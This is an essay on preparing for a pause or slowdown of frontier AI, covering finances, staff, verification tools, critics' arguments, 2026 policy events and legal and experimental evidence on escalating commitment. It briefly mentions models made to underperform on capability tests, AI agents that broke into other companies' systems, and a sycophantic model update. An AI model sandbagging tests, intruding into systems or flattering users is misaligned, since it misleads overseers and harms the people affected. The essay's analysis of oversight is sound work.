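Contributors to online forums on AI safety have debated what would happen if Anthropic paused alone, including whether competitors such as xAI are close enough to benefit or might pause too. A company also needs more ordinary preparations, starting with money. A one-year pause starting in late 2027 would leave Anthropic about $50 billion short if revenue stayed flat, or about $67 billion short if revenue fell by a quarter, before wages and other costs. Anthropic had more than that after selling shares, but investors gave it the money to grow, and it may spend most of it on capacity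 before it needs to pause. A pause fund would therefore need a rule against using it for anything else. Anthropic could also publish each quarter how many months of pause it can afford.

During a pause, the researchers who train new models would need other work, or rivals might hire them. By November 2026 Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring indefinitely, and it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Nobody outside the company knows how good training specialists are at this work. A plan would also have to settle what ends the pause. In the summer, teams had to meet security criteria before going back. The condition for ending the winter delay leaves much more room for impatience. Amodei said in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) that the delay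 could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

Employees would also have to know in advance that a pause could make them poorer. Someone with $2 million in Anthropic shares would lose $600,000 if the price fell by 30%. According to prospect theory, this would hurt most if they already thought of the $2 million as theirs. A clear warning when employees join might lead them to count on less, though nobody seems to have tested this at an AI company. How employees feel about such a loss could also affect the decision to pause. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so people with a great deal to lose could have the final say.

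Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But a shareholder can't tell from that warning how much income the company would give up to avoid the danger. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, a pause would surprise some people who bought shares, who would then have more reason to oppose it.

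No leading AI company appears to have published a plan for a pause that covers money, staff and shares. Anthropic's 2023 promise came closest, but it had no numbers. The company has since turned to arrangements that would apply to everyone. In June 2026 it called for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

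## Building the tools to slow AI before deciding to use them

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone because it thought a company that stopped would only let less careful rivals take the lead. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and many people at other AI companies proposed preparing for a slowdown that everyone would join, building the tools first and deciding later whether to use them. LILCO and OpenAI had prepared to go ahead, but this preparation would make it easier to hold back. It might create momentum that leads governments to slow AI without good reason, or false confidence that leads companies to keep going for too long.

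### What the two calls asked for

The earlier call is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, published on June 4, 2026. It reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's systems. Favaro and Clark think AI could eventually design and train its own successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. They want the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, but they don't call for a pause. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so. This is weaker than its 2023 promise because it depends on what rivals do and on a way of checking them that doesn't exist yet.

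On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories ask the US government to back an international project to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development at the frontier. They argue that society may need more time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

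Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that the workers don't ask anyone to slow down now. They also don't say what should trigger a slowdown or how long it should last. Some news reports missed the distinction between preparing for a slowdown and asking for one. Gold wrote for CNN that the workers had urged the government to slow the pace of AI, and a Fortune headline on Nolan's June article described Anthropic as urging a global pause.

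The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape its wording. But most employees did not sign. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that 9.8% of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI lab DeepMind.

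### What the tools would have to do

The signatories don't list the tools, and one of them, a Meta engineer, commented that people needed much more clarity about what pacing meant. Proposals from Anthropic and the AI Futures Project suggest four main kinds:

| Tool | Purpose | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirm that every developer has slowed or stopped | Companies and states can hide training |
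| Monitoring of training | Show what each company uses its computers for | Auditors need access to trade secrets |
| Capability measurement | Show when models reach a level that calls for slowing down | Companies can make models underperform in tests |
| Agreements between states | Settle what starts a slowdown, what ends it and who decides | One country that stays out can attract the industry |

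Anthropic considers verification harder for AI than for missiles. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips they use have many other uses. Whoever secretly continued while others stopped could also take the lead. Countries have built systems for checking compliance with arms treaties before, but it took decades.

Checking American companies would be easier than verifying an international agreement. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors with a trusted employee's access would be enough, backed by government penalties. Software could also prove mathematically what a computer had run without revealing the details. A foreign government controls its own buildings and could tamper with such software, so an international agreement would need hardware as well. Inspectors could install devices that monitor the traffic between chips, or modify data centers so that they could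 run finished models but not train new ones. Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared computers.

To catch a company that makes its models look weak, auditors could briefly train one of them on AI research tasks. If its score jumped, the earlier score had probably understated what the model could already do. The same measurements could help end a slowdown by showing whether safeguards had caught up with the models.

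### Why people signed and what opponents fear

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave the simplest reason for signing. He did not know whether or when the world would have to slow AI down, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for doing so. Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that Ball later explained he meant a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

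*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces comments from other signatories, who disagreed widely. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that slowing AI would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a sudden reaction in a crisis. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. But David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon, and his colleague Leo Gao wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

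Gao and Clyde had already decided they wanted a slowdown, while Hadfield had not. If governments build the tools and then use them, it may be because people like Gao persuaded those governments with arguments they would have made even if the tools had not been built. As with companies that book launches, building the tools would not necessarily have caused the decision to use them.

Some critics suspected that the signatories wanted rules to protect their companies from competition, or were advertising how powerful their products were. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, replies that every signatory he knows is sincere. He is probably right about them, but sincere people can still propose rules that benefit their employers. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would make it harder for smaller companies to catch up.

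Others fear what governments would do with the tools. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. Some signatories share part of this worry. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI in a few hands, but he thought people who started early could design something better than they would in a crisis.

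The risk of abuse depends partly on the tool. One AI Futures Project proposal would cap the share of computing that companies use for training at the same percentage for every company. Another would have experts estimate each company's risk, which would leave a hostile government more room to punish a company it disliked. But officials can act arbitrarily without new tools. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan describes the administration as intervening with few rules and little transparency. Clear rules could limit this power, although auditors inside the companies would give officials information they don't have now.

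Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superhuman AI, objected that the letter was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, someone would close it at once. He thought better security and oversight would do little to control an AI that was rapidly improving itself. He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but thought many of the signatories would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop". That seems likely, since some of them opposed stopping.

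### Full speed until the brake is ready

A company that supports building tools to slow AI can also use that work to justify developing AI at full speed until the tools are ready. OpenAI endorsed the letter on the grounds that the world would need to pace AI at some point, but gave no date or trigger. On September 3 it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for coordinated limits on AI development when safety could not keep up, according to Mink's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

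People can consistently believe that all companies should slow down together and that none should do it alone. But companies can use this position to justify moving at any speed until the tools for slowing down exist, and they can influence how long that takes. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejected the position in August, arguing that continuing had become so dangerous that a company should stop even if others didn't. He thought this would also make it easier for the others to stop.

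Some evidence points against a strong reassurance effect. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training that summer, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November, after endorsing the letter. But they may have been responding to security problems that would have forced them to act anyway.

An example shows when false confidence would outweigh the benefit of a brake. Suppose that developing AI at full speed carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and slowing down now would reduce it to 4%. A brake that works half the time would reduce the risk at full speed to 5%. Companies that would otherwise have slowed down, but now rely on the brake, raise the risk from 4% to 5%. Companies that would have kept going anyway halve it. If *r* is the probability that they would have slowed down without the brake, the brake makes things worse overall only when

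10 − 6*r* < 5,

which means *r* must be above 83%. Companies that say competition prevents them from slowing down are probably well below that. But if the brake works only one time in five, the risk at full speed is still 8%, and *r* needs to be only above 33%.

### Would a temporary pause end?

Opponents also worry that a pause would never end. Matthew Barnett made the best-known case for this in 2023, estimating a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Governments could ban it outright, keep extending a temporary pause, or regulate it so strictly that the rules amounted to a ban.

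His main examples come from nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium, which became part of a plan to close all its reactors. American law still allows new reactors, but the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep adding requirements.

Barnett expects something similar with AI because nobody can prove that a new system is safe, especially if it might hide its intentions. Governments might also fear a sudden jump in capabilities once companies used their stockpiled chips. If they extended the pause for that reason, the eventual jump would be larger.

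The German example is less convincing than it looks because the moratorium restored an earlier policy. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima. In the United States, cheap natural gas and cost overruns like Shoreham's also discouraged new reactors, so regulation was only one cause.

Barnett acknowledges that some moratoriums end. Biologists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under new safety rules. In 2014, the US government stopped funding some research on making viruses more dangerous, then lifted the ban three years later when it had a new system for reviewing proposals. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States did the same, but Barnett counts it among those that became permanent because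 a treaty followed in 1963.

In both biology cases, scientists or officials agreed on rules for resuming the work. Anthropic similarly argues that a credible pause needs rules for what would lift it and who would decide. Settling this in advance may make a pause more likely to end. But a well-prepared pause would also be less burdensome to continue. Suppose the first month of a pause is worth 100, the second 50, the third 33, and so on, because the most urgent work comes first. If each month imposes a burden of 40, a government should stop after two months. If better tools reduce the burden to 5, it should continue for 20. Outsiders might attribute the longer pause to momentum, although the lower burden fully justifies it.

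Barnett also expects the cost of training AI to fall so quickly that a long pause would need something like a global police state. Even if a ban made chips 11 times as expensive, they would return to their original price in seven to ten years if that price then halved every two to three years. A ban could remain law long after it stopped working, but if enforcement is really this hard, a permanent ban is less likely than Barnett's nuclear examples suggest.

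His examples also concern pauses that had already started, so they show little about the effect of having tools and leaving them unused. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is a closer example. Countries built a worldwide network of sensors to check for nuclear explosions, and it was nearly complete by 2025, but the treaty had still not come into force because several governments had not ratified it. Having a good way to verify the ban did not make them accept it. The network still detected North Korea's tests, so it was useful even though the treaty was not in force.

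### Who would design the pause

Even a pause that ended on time could be a bad one if the wrong people designed it. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, made this argument in *Press Play To Continue* in the spring of 2026, before the employees' letter. He considers the politicians and groups that might pass a pause in the United States, including people worried about jobs, the environment, the power of technology companies and human extinction. Most of these groups have more political influence than the people worried about extinction, whose demands would probably be the first dropped in a compromise.

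Politicians would also want a result before the next presidential primaries. They could pass a national ban in that time, but not negotiate a treaty. Leicht expects them to pass the ban and leave the treaty for later. Computing, money and researchers would then move abroad, possibly to countries where voters had less control over AI. He therefore thinks a pause by the United States alone would be worse than no pause.

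A critic argued in a published reply that this would require the safety advocates to have an oddly precise amount of influence, enough to make a pause popular but too little to shape it. The critic expects national security officials to oppose an American pause without a treaty, and the president to veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht answered that such officials would have to be strong enough to delay a popular pause but too weak or uninterested to prevent it. Both predict how people would behave in a political crisis that has not happened, so neither argument is very reliable.

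Preparation could make Leicht's scenario more or less likely, depending on what governments build first. Tools for monitoring American companies are easier to develop than tools for checking China. If a crisis came when only the tools for monitoring American companies were ready, a pause by the United States alone would look more attractive than it does now. The AI Futures Project thinks even such a pause could be worthwhile for a limited time, because the United States has a lead over China. But anyone who agrees with Leicht has good reason to want work on the tools for checking China to start early.

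Leicht himself supports some of the same preparation. He wants more transparency, governments that understand what the companies tell them, and independent auditors who assess AI systems. The auditors could start work without anyone agreeing to a pause. The critic's strongest objection is that Leicht has no plan if the auditors conclude that only a pause would be safe enough.

### How much difference preparation makes

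The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order American companies to stop improving their models today, with very little setup. The export controls that interrupted Anthropic's service show that officials can act quickly. But outsiders can't easily see whether a company is still training a new model, even though they notice when an existing one disappears.

Preparation matters more for an international agreement. Without it, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips because nobody could check what the chips were doing. If inspectors had already developed a way to limit chips to running existing models, the chips' owners could keep using them to earn money. There may also be little time to prepare. The group's members thought companies would most likely fully automate programming between 2027 and 2030, and they all wanted strict limits by that point.

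Suppose there is a 20% chance that a pause will be necessary. An improvised pause would cause a loss of 100, a prepared one would cause a loss of 40, and developing the tools would add 5. Preparation therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.2 × 60 − 5 = 7. But having the tools might also lead governments to pause when they don't need to. If they do so with probability *u* in the other 80% of cases, the expected loss rises by 0.8 × 40 × *u* = 32*u*. Preparing is still worthwhile if *u* is below about 22%. The limit would be higher if unprepared governments might fail to pause at all when they needed to.

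Pilots probably raise *u* more than research does, because they are already a mild form of pacing. The AI Futures Project wants companies to try its safety research requirement at 5–20% of their computing. Its members disagree about whether strict limits would be good today, but they all support starting the pilots now. They expect early pacing to build experience and set a precedent that makes later pacing easier. Someone who fears unnecessary pauses could oppose the pilots because of that precedent. Developing a device that monitors chips sets a much weaker precedent, since nobody has to slow down.

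Experience could also make people less willing to pause again. If a pilot were expensive and seemed to achieve nothing, companies would have a good argument against the next one. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee who signed the letter, supports significant work on restraint. But he warns in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the drawbacks of the options actually available may outweigh their benefits, even while serious risks remain.

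### Evidence from solar geoengineering

Nobody has measured *u* for AI. The closest comparison is solar geoengineering, where opponents of research raised both the slippery-slope and the moral-hazard objections.

In 2016 the economists Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz published a more direct test of the moral-hazard objection. They gave more than 650 people in Germany the chance to give up money to offset carbon emissions. Some had first learned about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Those who had spent more on offsets than the others, apparently because they saw the technology as a threat.

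Similarly, an AI company that thinks governments can impose an expensive pause may work harder on safety to avoid one. But the people in the experiment did not stand to lose a fortune if they stopped polluting. AI companies earn money by releasing new models, so they may welcome reassurance that ordinary people would reject.

People can also forgo a useful tool because they expect it to make others complacent. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) tested this with a group game. Players acting as citizens contributed money to prevent a simulated climate disaster, while another player decided whether to use geoengineering. The citizens kept contributing when geoengineering was in use, but the players in charge had expected them to stop, and so used it less than they should have. Governments could make the same mistake by refusing to develop tools to slow AI because they overestimate how much those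 tools would encourage recklessness.

The evidence on whether research leads to use is much thinner. Harvard's scientists abandoned their planned outdoor experiment in 2024. No government is known to have started cooling the planet, although scientists have studied the idea for decades. But the scientists could not stop someone else from trying the technology, even though they had not decided to use it themselves. In 2022 a small American company began releasing balloons filled with sulfur dioxide and selling credits for the cooling it said they would cause.

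A company acting alone is less likely to use tools for pausing AI than tools for geoengineering, because it can release a balloon but can't make its rivals stop training. A government can make them stop, and it could also use monitoring tools for purposes their designers never intended. Geoengineering research gives some reason to doubt that preparation makes people complacent, but it is little help in predicting how governments would use a tool built for them.

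### What happened by December 2026

In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding that they pause AI development immediately. He cited the employees' letter as a call for a "pause button" and reminded the companies of their past promises to stop. Sanders had used a request for the option to slow down as an argument for stopping now, as some opponents had feared. But he had been calling for a halt to data center construction since December 2025, so the letter gave him a new argument for something he already wanted.

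On September 3, five state legislators behind AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework together at once and let independent parties verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They mention AI agents that had hacked other companies, but not the employees' letter. Competition law could make such negotiations risky. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond had suggested using the Defense Production Act, which can shield some industry agreements from antitrust cases.

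Later that month Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason's November 2026 article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* describes a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain warning signs, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The signatories had wanted to build the tools before deciding whether to slow down, but passing the bill would mean deciding first. It has not become law. In November Casar said his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which would more closely address the danger the employees described.

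The White House chose voluntary commitments. President Trump and AI companies signed an accord on September 29, and the administration set deadlines under it on December 3. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors could later help monitor a slowdown, but none of these deadlines requires the companies to develop a way to carry one out.

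The letter may have influenced some of this, but the timing doesn't show how much. A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, which alarmed employees and politicians. Officials had also begun restricting new models before the letter appeared, and the day after it appeared, Sam Altman said he had talked to the White House about the need to slow AI.

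## Rules that keep the choice open: environmental law and tests with executives

Officials may soon prepare ways to slow AI down, and companies will keep preparing launches while their tests are unfinished. Rules might stop this work from settling the decision, as American environmental law has tried to do since 1970. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study a major project's environmental effects before deciding on it. An agency may still choose a harmful project if it has properly studied the harm first. Researchers have also tested such rules on managers by giving them bad news about a product they had launched and trying different ways to get them to discontinue it.

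### A whaling contract signed before the study

The Makah, a tribe in Washington State, hunted whales for some 1,500 years and kept the right to do so in a treaty of 1855. They stopped in the 1920s, after commercial whalers had nearly wiped out the gray whale. The whales recovered, and in 1995 the tribe asked the US government to help it get an international quota of up to five a year. The Ninth Circuit's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states, sets out what followed:

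| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1996 | The federal ocean agency, NOAA, signs a contract promising to propose a quota |
| June 1996 | The government proposes it to the International Whaling Commission, then withdraws it for lack of votes |
| June 1997 | A lawyer for opponents complains that there has been no environmental study |
| August 1997 | NOAA publishes a draft study |
| October 13, 1997 | NOAA and the tribe sign a second contract |
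| October 17, 1997 | NOAA's final study finds no significant effect on the environment |
| October 18, 1997 | The commission's annual meeting opens, and it later approves a quota |

The judges ruled two to one that the study had come too late. An agency has to finish such a study before making an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources", and the majority thought NOAA had made one when it signed the first contract. If the study had then found serious effects, NOAA might have had to break its promise, and the majority considered it highly likely that this had slanted the study. NOAA had written in it that any sign of withdrawing support could "plunge the Tribe into a difficult controversy with the United States". That may be a good reason to keep a promise, but it is unrelated to the hunt's effect on the whales.

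The court recognized that an agency can prefer one option before it starts a study, and that it can do preliminary work. In an earlier case, the Forest Service had drawn up a tentative schedule, which the court accepted because the agency was free to change it. NOAA could have kept the same freedom by promising to propose the quota only if the study found no significant effect. An AI company could put a similar condition in its contracts with customers, so that a failed safety test would release it from the launch date. Customers might want a lower price in return, but the company would owe them no cancellation fee.

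Judge Andrew Kleinfeld dissented because he thought NOAA was still free enough to choose. Even after the commission approved a quota, NOAA had to issue regulations before anyone could hunt, and the second contract did not oblige it to issue them. He also thought an earlier study would have been a waste, and compared it to hiring the band for a wedding before the couple were engaged. The documents ran to 200 pages, and the commission had seemed likely to refuse the quota.

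Kleinfeld's strongest objection was that the majority had found nothing wrong with the study itself. He accepted that the officials wanted a particular answer, but warned that if courts treated every written sign of this as evidence of bias, agencies would stop writing such things down and would pick people who could be relied on to reach the conclusion they wanted. Auditing an AI company by reading its internal messages could have the same effect. But reading only the finished study isn't enough either, because it can be accurate in everything it covers and still omit the test that mattered, as OpenAI's launch tests omitted sycophancy in April 2025.

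The court suspended the contract and ordered a new study, which NOAA would have to show was objective. The majority wondered whether officials who had already made a commitment could still evaluate the issue honestly. When the dispute returned to the Ninth Circuit in *Anderson v. Evans* (2004), the government had again approved a quota without the full impact statement that NEPA requires for projects with significant effects. The court reviewed the new, shorter assessment, found that substantial questions remained, and again ruled against the government.

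In June 2024 the government allowed the Makah to take up to 25 whales over ten years, half of what they had first asked for. Perhaps the original study had been roughly right, or perhaps NOAA's early promise still influenced its decision. Either way, the Makah waited more than two decades to use a treaty right, so keeping a decision open can seriously hurt the people who depend on it.

### The causeway to Sears Island

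NOAA had signed its commitment, but people can also become committed to a project without signing anything. In the First Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, described how this happens.

Maine wanted to build a six-berth cargo terminal on undeveloped Sears Island instead of expanding the existing port on the mainland opposite. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued that the project's environmental study was inadequate. For example, the study had estimated that builders would clear 50 acres of wild land, but the figure turned out to be 124. The Sierra Club asked the court to halt construction while it considered the case. The trial judge refused, partly because Maine could always remove the causeway to the island if it lost.

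Breyer thought the judge had overlooked how support for the project would grow during construction. Officials, workers and suppliers would become attached to it, and businesses that moved to the island would lobby to keep the causeway. Under NEPA, a court could normally order only a better study, not a different decision. The further the project had gone, the more likely that asking an administrator to read a new document would be "an exercise in futility".

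He contrasted NEPA with a law protecting land that Alaska Natives use for hunting and fishing. That law also limits what agencies can decide, so a court can order them to change a project even late in the process. If a rule only requires people to consider the evidence, courts have to enforce it early. The same should be true of rules that only require an AI company to publish its test results.

Breyer mentioned a possible human instinct not to tear down what has been built, which is close to the completion effect, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Once most of a causeway is built, finishing it may be the better choice even for an unbiased administrator who would never have started it. Training officials to ignore sunk costs would not change this, but a rule that delayed the spending until after the study would.

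Breyer relied on an earlier First Circuit case about oil leases off Georges Bank, a fishing ground east of Massachusetts. The government argued that selling the leases did no harm yet because the buyers still needed permits to drill. The court replied that companies and officials would start planning around the leases. The Ninth Circuit had been more lenient with oil leases, letting an agency postpone the full environmental study if it kept the power to forbid drilling. The cases raised different legal questions, but the First Circuit also had a broader idea of commitment, which included whether officials would still be willing to use their power to refuse. An AI company that has booked a launch can nearly always cancel it, so only the First Circuit's approach would detect a problem.

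Breyer was describing how he thought bureaucracies behave, not reporting measurements. He also stressed that courts should not halt projects automatically, because a delay can do more harm than it prevents. The District of Maine reconsidered in *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989) and stopped the project that May. Maine gave up the terminal in 1996, so nobody found out how hard a finished causeway would have been to remove.

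### What was left of the law after 2025

Many of NEPA's rules on timing came from regulations written by the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office. One barred agencies from taking steps that would limit their choice of alternatives before the study was complete. In February 2025, after an order from President Trump, the council announced it was withdrawing all these regulations, and the withdrawal took effect in April. Agencies rewrote their own procedures that summer. Several moved much of the detail from binding regulations into handbooks, which are easier to change.

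NEPA itself is still in force, so agencies must prepare a detailed statement for major federal actions that significantly affect the environment. The statement must cover any irreversible commitment of federal resources. The court rulings on timing have not been overturned, but the majority in the whaling case relied partly on the withdrawn regulations, so the government can now argue that the ruling carries less weight.

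In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had wanted the project's environmental study to cover the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. All eight justices who took part disagreed. Justice Kavanaugh's opinion, which four of the others joined, told judges to defer to agencies on what to study and in how much detail. It also held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects.

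The railway's regulator had finished its study before approving the line, so the ruling does not change the timing requirement. The ruling may still make early commitments harder to challenge. In a 1985 case that the whaling majority cited, the Forest Service wanted to build a road before studying the logging it would serve. The Ninth Circuit objected that the road, once built, would bias the decision toward logging. Opponents can probably still make this argument when one agency controls both projects, but less easily when a different company will carry out the second one.

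The Supreme Court also suggested that a flawed study may not justify overturning an approval unless there is reason to think a better study might have changed the agency's decision. This saves time when the flaw is trivial. But an agency that committed itself early is the least likely to change its decision, so it could benefit from the commitment that the timing rule is meant to prevent.

NEPA applies to federal agencies, so it can affect a data center that needs a federal permit but not a company's decision to release a model. A company would have to adopt a similar rule voluntarily, or a legislature would have to impose one.

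### Executives with a failing product

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested whether such rules work. In controlled experiments, senior executives decided whether to withdraw a new product that had failed after launch. The researchers tested five decision aids.

Better information made little difference, and neither did having executives commit at the launch to a stopping rule they had written themselves. The most effective aid was having a new person make the final decision, followed closely by a stopping rule that someone else had set. No aid removed the bias completely.

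*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that between 45% and 100% of the executives kept the product, depending on the condition. Twenty academic experts saw the same financial information, and all of them chose to withdraw the product. In the control group, which served as the benchmark, 14 of 41 people (34%) kept it. The best of the other conditions was 11 percentage points worse, a gap that chance could explain in groups of this size. Since a third of the control group also made the wrong choice, some of the executives may have kept the product because they misread the figures, not because they were committed to it.

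Some executives ignored the rule they had written, a problem an outsider can address by enforcing the rule. Others may have written a rule so lenient that it never applied. To address that, an outsider has to help write the rule.

### Responsibility or belief

A new decision maker helps, and the usual explanation is that newcomers have no earlier decision to defend. Biyalogorsky and colleagues suspected that newcomers might do better because they had never believed in the product, and designed an experiment to separate the two explanations.

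The researchers gave 142 people, mostly MBA students and the rest midlevel managers, a case about a company considering a $2.5 million investment in an improved truck valve. Some participants decided whether to launch it and then took charge of the product. Others only gave anonymous forecasts to a boss who made the decision, and worked on something else for the next two years. Both groups then learned that the valve's market share was well below the forecast because of a production problem that nobody could fix. The company would do better to stop and sell the equipment. The researchers excluded participants who had opposed the launch or seemed likely to. Of the remaining 130, 68 (52%) kept the valve.

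Participants who had been more optimistic at the start judged the same market share more favorably. An analyst had told everyone that market share accounted for 70% of the product's success and market growth for only 8%. Growth had turned out better than expected, and participants still tended to give more weight to whatever had gone well and less to whatever had gone badly. An AI team whose model passed a hacking test but failed a deception test could similarly decide that deception mattered less than it had thought. To prevent this, the company could decide how much each test counts before anyone sees the results.

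Biyalogorsky and colleagues concluded that initial beliefs drove the escalation and that responsibility was not necessary for it. Their evidence for the role of beliefs is good, but they may have dismissed responsibility too quickly. Being responsible multiplied the odds of keeping the valve by about 2.3 before they adjusted for what people believed after the bad news, and by about 2.2 after the adjustment. The adjusted estimate was no longer statistically significant, mainly because it was less precise. The true effect could be anything from a slight reduction in the odds to a sixfold increase.

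If beliefs matter this much, a new decision maker should be someone who has not already been persuaded. An executive who joined an AI company last month and has been in launch meetings ever since may be a poor choice. Such early persuasion could also help explain why, in Guenzel's study of takeovers, at least half of the effect of an accidental price increase remained under a new chief executive. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite similar evidence from commercial lending, where changing the person in charge of a loan reduced escalation but did not eliminate it. They also recommend that decision makers write down how they might be wrong, though they doubt that any of these methods is foolproof.

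### Whether to forgive a failure

People may also find it easier to stop if they don't expect to be punished for having started. In a laboratory study, *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) found that escalation fell when they made failure less threatening, set minimum targets in advance, or judged people on how they made a decision instead of on how it turned out.

Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, had found nearly the opposite about reassurance. They asked 123 employees of an international engineering firm, all with managerial experience, to imagine running one of its divisions. The division had set aside $100,000 to win a $1 million order and spent $60,000 of it, but the customer now seemed likely to choose a competitor. Participants could either stop and lose the $60,000, or spend the other $40,000 for a 20% chance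 of getting the whole $100,000 back, an expected loss of $80,000.

Some participants imagined that they had approved the spending themselves, and others that a predecessor had. The experimenters described the original decision as either good or poor judgment. These are the numbers who chose to continue:

| | Told it was good judgment | Told it was poor judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Had approved the spending | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
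| Took over from a predecessor | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Overall, 50% of those who had approved the spending continued, compared with 45% of those who took over, so replacing the manager made little difference. Replacement helped only when managers had been praised. Dunegan and colleagues therefore suggested keeping the original managers and emphasizing how badly the project was going.

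One imaginary sale is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The experimenters also worded the options differently, offering the praised group a chance to "save" $40,000 and the criticized group a chance to "accept a loss" of $60,000. Participants may have taken praise as a sign that the sale was still winnable, or may have thought that a $1 million order was worth more to their firm than the $100,000 in the question. Everyone also received accurate information, whereas managers in a real company may hide bad news if they expect criticism.

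The two studies are easier to reconcile if we separate forgiving people from praising their project. An AI company can promise its staff that canceling a model won't hurt their careers without telling them the model was a good bet. Nobody seems to have tested this approach at an AI company, but it would avoid both the false encouragement in Dunegan's experiment and the fear that Simonson and Staw tried to reduce.

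### Projects divided into stages

Most of these experiments began with a commitment to a single plan. AI companies often prepare in stages and say they will decide later whether to go on, which is closer to buying an option. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, found that this can reverse the usual advice to replace the original decision maker. In several studies, they presented a project from the start as an option whose value depended on a later event. People who had assessed the project this way took bad news about that event more seriously than newcomers did and were less likely to escalate their commitment, so it was better to keep them in charge.

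This is consistent with the finding that early beliefs distort later judgments. People who start out believing a project will succeed may explain away a bad test result, while people who start out believing it is worth trying unless the test fails have been watching for that result. An AI company could therefore tell its launch team in January which result in April would end the project. But the staff have to believe it, and if the company also announces a launch date, they will probably see the launch as planned rather than optional.

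The kind of option may also matter. Guha (2009) found in *Two Essays on Escalation of Commitment* that managers made more mistakes with put options, which let them sell something they own, than with call options, which let them acquire something. He attributed the difference to a feeling of ownership. A company that treats a model as already launched unless somebody objects gives its managers something to lose. It might do better to treat the model as unreleased until somebody approves it, which OpenAI did not do with the sycophantic update. This suggestion goes well beyond what Guha tested, but it would be easy to try.

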